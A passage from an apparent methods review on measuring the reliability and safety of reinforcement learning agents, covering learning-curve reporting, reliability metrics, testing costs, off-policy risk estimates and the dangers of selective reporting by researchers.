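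This is good advice for comparing learners, but it can miss safety failures. A catastrophe at 30 million frames, for example, would fall between two reporting points. Averaging the whole curve doesn't solve the problem either. In the game Centipede, a Sarsa agent reached a high score early and then collapsed, yet its average over training still made it look much better than the steadier DQN. Machado and colleagues published their full learning curves, which are less likely to mislead readers than any single summary.

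*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman et al., 2019) covers both phases. It measures how much performance varies over time within a run, between runs, and between test episodes of a fixed policy. For each, it reports the typical spread and the average of the worst outcomes. One measure records how far an agent falls below its earlier peak, which would reveal the collapse in Centipede.

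Chan and colleagues' results support testing the two phases separately, because reliable training did not predict a reliable final policy. On simulated robots, SAC and TD3, a similar algorithm, had the best median performance during training, and SAC was the more reliable of the two in training by every measure. But both were relatively unreliable after learning, when the researchers tested the last checkpoint of each run for 30 episodes.

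These measures are still in use. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies them to agents that defend computer networks, both during training and on fixed policies. Because the measures only track variation in reward, they miss any harm that the reward leaves out. They therefore need to be reported with the separate cost column that Ray and colleagues proposed.

Patterson and colleagues ask researchers to decide what they want to claim and then choose a measure that fits, rather than prescribing a standard set of measures. This suits a field with many aims, but it relies on the researcher's judgement and makes results from different groups harder to compare.

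Recent papers on safety vary widely in what they report. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* comes close to good practice by plotting training return, test return and cumulative violations separately against the number of steps. GS and colleagues test the finished policy more thoroughly, running it under many levels of sensor and motor noise to find the conditions in which it is reliable. But the buyer in their setup never sees the training run, so a buyer who plans to let the agent continue learning would have to ask the seller for the training log.

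### Cost, danger and selective reporting

The full set of tests takes little computing time in a fast simulator. Running 3,000 episodes for each of four combinations of exploration and safeguard, at five checkpoints in each of ten training runs, requires 600,000 episodes, or 600 million steps at 1,000 steps per episode. For comparison, Tomilin and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with PPO for 500 million steps in 13 minutes on one graphics processor.

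This much testing takes too long on a real robot. If an episode lasts one minute, a test of 3,000 episodes takes 50 hours, and the 20 tests for a single training run would take 1,000 hours. The developer should then give priority to testing the final checkpoint under the conditions of use, and run the other tests in simulation or with fewer episodes, although this will leave some questions open. Patterson and colleagues argue that a laboratory that can afford only one rat should do different research. The same reasoning suggests that a developer who cannot run a proper test should make a narrower claim, such as "No collisions in 40 supervised trips."

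Removing a safeguard to see what happens is dangerous outside a simulator. One alternative is to leave it on and count the actions it blocks. Another is to estimate a new policy's risk without running it, using the records of an old, safe policy and giving more weight to the actions that the new one would take more often. Suppose the old policy for a delivery vehicle overtakes in 10 per cent of cases and waits in the rest, and violations follow 2 per cent of overtakes and 0.1 per cent of waits. A new policy that overtakes in half of all cases should have a violation rate of about 1 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the old one.

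The estimate fails for actions that the old policy never took, as with the new films in the recommendation study. It also becomes unreliable over long episodes because the weights multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 successive actions, a single episode gets a weight of about a million. Prinster and colleagues cap the weights and restrict the new policy accordingly, so that it stays close to behaviour for which there is evidence. Their method is therefore little help to a developer who wants to deploy a policy very different from the old one.

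Collecting more measures also gives a developer more chances to find one that favours their method. If two equally good methods are compared on ten independent measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing a false difference, the chance of at least one false difference is about 40 per cent. A developer can also report selectively when the differences are real. On the CRAX benchmark, for example, P3O would win a comparison of learning speed but lose one of violations during training.

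Selecting which runs to report can also easily make an algorithm look steadier than it is. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce the published results for SAC on a simulated running robot. With 30 runs, performance varied more than the original paper reported. When they deliberately kept only the best five runs, the results came closer to the published ones. This does not prove that the original researchers selected their runs.

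To make it harder to pick favorable results, Patterson and colleagues recommend exploring many measures at first, then fixing the choice and running the final comparison on additional or different environments. Chan and colleagues designed their measures with few adjustable settings for the same reason. Neither precaution stops a company that keeps its early results private from reporting only the favorable ones. Filing a dated plan with someone outside the team before training begins would let outsiders check whether the published measures, checkpoints and runs are the ones the developer originally chose.
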